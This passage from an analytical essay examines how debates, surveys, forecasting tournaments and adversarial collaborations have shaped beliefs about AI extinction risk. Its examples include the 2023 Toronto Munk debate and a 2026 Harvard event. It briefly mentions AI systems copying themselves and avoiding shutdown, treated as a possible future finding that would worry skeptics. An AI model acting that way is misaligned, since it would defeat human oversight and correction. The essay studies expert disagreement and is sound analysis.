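A debate with one speaker from each camp accurately shows that experts disagree, but it is a poor guide to how likely extinction is. Either camp can also accuse the organisers of false balance. A skeptic may say that fear of extinction is a fringe view that doesn't deserve half the programme, and someone in the concerned camp may say the same of confident dismissal. To settle the complaint, the organisers would have to decide who counts as an expert on something that has never happened. Giving alignment specialists and other AI experts equal weight, as Alexander does, could produce a different balance of opinion from a simple headcount.

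A headcount of experts doesn't give the full-information belief either, because the experts have mostly read the same studies. A hundred similar opinions are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent findings. To divide the time in proportion to the evidence, an organiser would need to know the balance of the evidence before the debate began, and could then tell the audience without holding a debate.

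### What a better format can do

In these experiments, the clearest way to offset eloquence was to limit length and speed, which removed the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. A debate could apply the same limit to both sides, but a tight limit, like equal time, would force the side with more evidence to leave some of it out. Organisers could instead limit the number of claims in each turn and allow more turns for as long as either side has something new to add. Few audiences would stay for that, so the format suits written debates better than live ones.

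Cross-questioning lets an advocate challenge an inflated finding before the audience moves on. A questioner who can explain why the finding is weaker than it sounds can correct a listener who treats a doubling as a tripling. But cross-questioning also rewards quick speakers, and a researcher who needs a day to check a figure may look evasive merely for being careful. Being able to question the debaters didn't make Khan and colleagues' human judges more accurate.

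In a written exchange, both sides have time to check their facts, and the reader can stop, reread and follow a quotation to its source. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections, a problem that readers avoid when they set their own pace. Writing alone doesn't protect readers, though, since all of the AI's wins came in text. Some people also don't finish long essays, and those who read only the essay by the author they already like see only one side's case.

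A short neutral summary could reach people who would never read either essay. It could count each finding once, however many articles repeat it, and leave out claims that have turned out to be false. Koehler's results suggest that the summary should replace the two opposing comments, not accompany them, because participants who saw only the percentages judged expert agreement most accurately. But such a summary would leave out the arguments, which Mill wanted people to hear from someone who believes them.

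A small slant in the summary would also affect everyone who relied on it. If both camps had to approve the text, each could remove a slant against itself. They could probably agree on which questions a survey included or what a test measured, but the summary might have to give two numbers for how far a finding should move the odds. A reader who took the higher number for each of the six doublings could still end up far from a reader who took the lower one.

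## What happened when the camps argued about AI risk

The two camps have argued in front of live audiences, in a forecasting contest and in joint projects. In several cases, somebody recorded what people believed before and after. These records show how far people's beliefs moved, but they don't directly show whether the beliefs moved towards the full-information belief.

### A vote in Toronto

The best-known debate took place on 22 June 2023 in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, on the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the Santa Fe Institute's Melanie Mitchell against it.

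Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience voted for the motion at the start and 33% against. When the organisers asked the audience whether the debate might change their minds, 92% said yes, which the moderator called extraordinary.

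The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. They first showed a result of 61% to 39%, and a reader of von Wendt's post later quoted their final tally as 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives four points, probably because of rounding.

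### What a three-point swing can mean

Munk Debates (2023) also stated in a news item that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. But the fall in the yes vote from 67% to 64% is only the net change. The result would have been the same if 20% of the audience had moved from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, in which case 37% would have switched sides.

Chance alone could also produce this swing. If every listener had a 9% chance of switching for reasons unrelated to the arguments, about six of every hundred listeners would move from yes to no and three would move from no to yes, because twice as many started on the yes side. Uneven response rates are another possible explanation, because nobody knows how many people replied to the email vote. If no one changed their mind, but 50% of the yes voters and 57% of the no voters replied, the result would again be 64% to 36%.

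Even a genuine swing in audience opinion depends on what the audience already knew. In the ten-findings example, someone who has heard only the concerned camp drops from 88% to 31% after hearing both camps. The skeptics would win the swing, although the full evidence should raise a newcomer's belief from 10% to 31%. A listener who had heard only the skeptics would move up instead. One reader who commented under von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points the reader already knew.

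The motion also set no threshold for how probable a catastrophe had to be. Tegmark put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. LeCun compared it to the chance that an asteroid wipes us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell declined to give a figure. A listener whose estimate fell from 30% to 3% during the debate might vote yes both times, because a 3% chance of extinction is still a threat.

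People could vote no for two different reasons. By von Wendt's account, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but that people would build it to be docile, while Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. If LeCun is right about the timing, Mitchell's reason for not worrying is wrong. Von Wendt, who admits he is heavily biased towards the concerned camp, suspects that this split helped the no side by making LeCun look like the moderate on stage, but he calls the idea highly speculative.

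Von Wendt misheard one of the numbers and first listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range referred to superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. If a viewer who cared enough to tabulate the arguments could make this mistake, some of the people voting by email probably did too.

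Other organisers let the audience vote "undecided". At a debate covered by VICE on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence", the opening vote was 30% for, 41% against and 29% undecided. The reporter, who had felt well informed, voted against the motion at the start and switched by the end. A yes-or-no vote forces undecided people to pick a side, and they may be the easiest to persuade.

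### A Harvard audience in 2026

Some organisers have asked for probabilities instead of votes. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

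In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The average answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved up a range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. People chose among seven ranges, and 61% chose the same one both times. Among the others, 29 went up and six went down. Answers changed most among the people who knew least.

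| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. Before the event, familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates.

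Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard Soares' case, so hearing it again did not raise their odds. Only two of the ten experts changed their odds, so neither explanation has much support.

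The event was more like hearing one advocate than two. Kestin raised objections, but nobody on stage had the job of winning for the other side. Newcomers who hear a competent case for the first time usually move towards it, whether or not it is correct. To learn more, an organiser would have to let similar newcomers also hear an equally skilled skeptic, with the speakers in random order.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. That ratio compares the claim that audience members were more likely to move up than down with the claim that both were equally likely, so it isn't evidence about AI. The audience also differed from other groups before anyone spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, gave a median of 5%.

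The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. The paper presents this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. An audience that takes one side's case at face value would also grow more confident, so the increase doesn't show that anyone became better informed. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, but the survey was anonymous and the figures are published, so others can check the paper's interpretation.

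### Paying forecasters to persuade each other

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months to make up their minds, while live audiences have an evening. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) in 2022 for four stages of forecasting and discussion.

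The institute designed the rewards to favour accuracy and persuasion that made other people more accurate. In principle, this removes the main fault of a debate, where a speaker gains by persuading people of something false. But an organiser can apply such a rule directly only if it can check the answers before paying the forecasters, which is impossible for a forecast about extinction by 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

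Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
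| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures support the experts' picture of AI progress, but how strongly depends on whether the four results are independent. Multiplying each column treats them as independent and gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3.

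It would also be a mistake to apply that ratio to extinction, since a person can expect fast progress and still think that companies will control the result. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

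Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The skeptical camp can cite this as support for its view that dramatic predictions usually fail. The concerned camp can answer that the four AI results show when doubting such predictions leads to errors. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

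### Eight weeks of working together

In April and May 2023, the same institute tried adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on questions they have agreed on in advance. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed.

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants because they disagreed strongly about AI risk. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant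 spent 31.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (median) | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The gap remains huge when measured in odds. Moving a skeptic from 0.12% to 20% would take nearly eight independent findings that each double the odds, and no findings that lower them.

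The groups did better at finding out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their beliefs most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, since they were unimpressed by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years passed without these abilities appearing.

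On average, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. The figure is small partly as a matter of logic, since if both groups agreed that one question would settle the matter, they would already have to disagree sharply about its answer. The institute similarly argues that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a single question that would resolve their disagreement.

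The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' were more often about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. An experiment that resolved one group's doubts might not change the other group's views. Neither group placed much weight on the near-term economic effects of AI, although public arguments often focus on them.

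Their forecasts for the longer term were closer:

- The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.
- Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broad set of bad outcomes that included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being.
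- The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The skeptics expected it in 2450.

These 22 people therefore disagreed mostly about speed and about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. The figures for 2100 alone leave out most of this.

Scientists in other fields report a similar mixture of stubbornness and progress. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that the limits of each theory had become clearer. Unlike the scientists quoted there, who could run studies together and see the results, the forecasters in the AI project could only agree on which results would matter.

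### Opponents who write together

A joint text is a less demanding form of collaboration. In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. That November, they joined Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027* in publishing a list of views they shared.

The camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do roughly everything people can. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure, and that governments need to follow the industry closely and would benefit from more transparency.

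Given the agreement on "if", much of what had looked like a dispute over whether AI is dangerous turned out to be about how soon a certain kind of AI will arrive. The main difference lay elsewhere in the forecasters' project, whose two groups gave nearly the same chance of very capable AI by 2100. The skeptical camp evidently includes both people who doubt that dangerous systems are coming soon and people who expect them but doubt that they will kill everyone, much like Mitchell and LeCun in Toronto.

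*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind such differences into those about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. When LeCun and Tegmark argued about whether a danger that people can prevent is a "threat", they were partly disagreeing about a definition. When strong AGI will arrive is a question of fact, and whether it would seek power is a question about causes. Of these three questions, only the last two require more evidence about AI.

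Shared sentences are fairly trustworthy, because each side had a reason to strike out anything that helped the other too much. But a joint text contains only what all the signatories accept. If Narayanan thinks a finding leaves the odds unchanged and Kokotajlo thinks it doubles them, they may include the finding without saying how much it matters, or leave it out. A reader who skips their separate essays could wrongly conclude that the two groups barely disagree.

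### Comparing the formats

Any of these formats could give an audience new evidence, a clearer idea of where the camps disagree, or a reason to change its mind.

| Format | New evidence | Where the disagreement lies | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto debate | Little; the speakers mostly used familiar arguments | Blurred, because the two skeptics held different views | Three points in the vote, which chance could explain |
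| Harvard event | None about AI | One speaker's view, with a moderator's objections | Average up six points, mostly among people who knew less |
| Persuasion tournament | Forecasts that people can now check | Between experts and superforecasters, mainly over AI | Neither side materially moved the other |
| Adversarial collaboration | Questions that will have answers by 2030 | Speed, and what happens after AI becomes very capable | 25% to 20%, and 0.10% to 0.12% |
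| Joint text on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* | None | Mainly when strong AGI will arrive | Not measured |

The formats that did most to pinpoint where the camps disagreed changed few minds, while the event that changed the most minds, at Harvard, had only one advocate. A funder who judged these events by how much they shifted opinion would fund more like Harvard's, and would learn little about whether audiences were getting closer to the truth.

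None of the formats produced much new hard evidence about AI. The participants relied mainly on existing findings, and no skeptic in Toronto could demand a company's unpublished test results. The forecasting projects did add something, because they committed people to predictions that could later be checked against events. When a debater is wrong about the next three years, people usually notice only after the debate is over.

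### Does lasting disagreement mean that advocacy failed?

One reading is that the adversarial collaboration counts against advocacy as a route to truth about AI risk. Its participants were able, well informed and patient, but their final estimates of the risk still differed more than a hundredfold. If 80 hours of reading and argument can't bring a superforecaster and an AI safety researcher closer together, two speeches won't do much for a lay audience.

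Two readers commenting on the institute's summary discussed why the concerned camp relies on longer arguments. One suggested that it has to because it predicts a break with history, while a skeptic can just point out that nothing like it has happened before. The other thought this was probably right but didn't help the concerned camp, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade people with a good predictive record, this reader said, it probably isn't good enough, especially when its supporters have a strong emotional stake in it. This reply relies on the superforecasters' judgment, so their poor record on AI benchmarks weakens it.

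On the other reading, the two groups started from different beliefs. Suppose one person begins at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both see all ten findings and weigh them identically. Together the findings multiply the odds by four, so the first person ends at 31% and the second at about 0.4%. They disagree even though neither has made a mistake and no advocate has hidden anything. The full-information belief of 31% is correct only for an audience that started at 10%.

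The collaboration partly supports this reading. The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding a less likely cause of their disagreement. However, one commenter noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's opening point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction.

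But different starting points can't explain everything. If the two groups had received the same new evidence and agreed on its strength, both would have moved in the same direction. Instead, the concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the skeptics' rose by a fifth. The groups may have learned a little from each other, or each may have made a small concession. The medians of 11 people can also shift this much by chance.

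The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the skeptics mostly didn't. This disagreement about likelihood ratios would remain even if both groups had started at 10%. Advocates could help, for example by examining how well such arguments have predicted events in other fields. They could also argue about starting points based on history, such as whether past technologies or past extinctions are the better comparison.

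One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Learning from trusted peers' opinions can be reasonable, but if everyone in a camp waits for the others to move, a good argument may have no visible effect for years, followed by a large one.

The bigger limitation in studying what an audience can learn is that these projects measured the opponents' beliefs, not those of Mill's calmer bystander. A bystander who reads the collaboration's results can learn which events would impress each camp and watch for them, without deciding who is right today. When one happens, she will still have to judge it herself, as Mounk and Kaplan's listeners had to do with the attack on Hugging Face.
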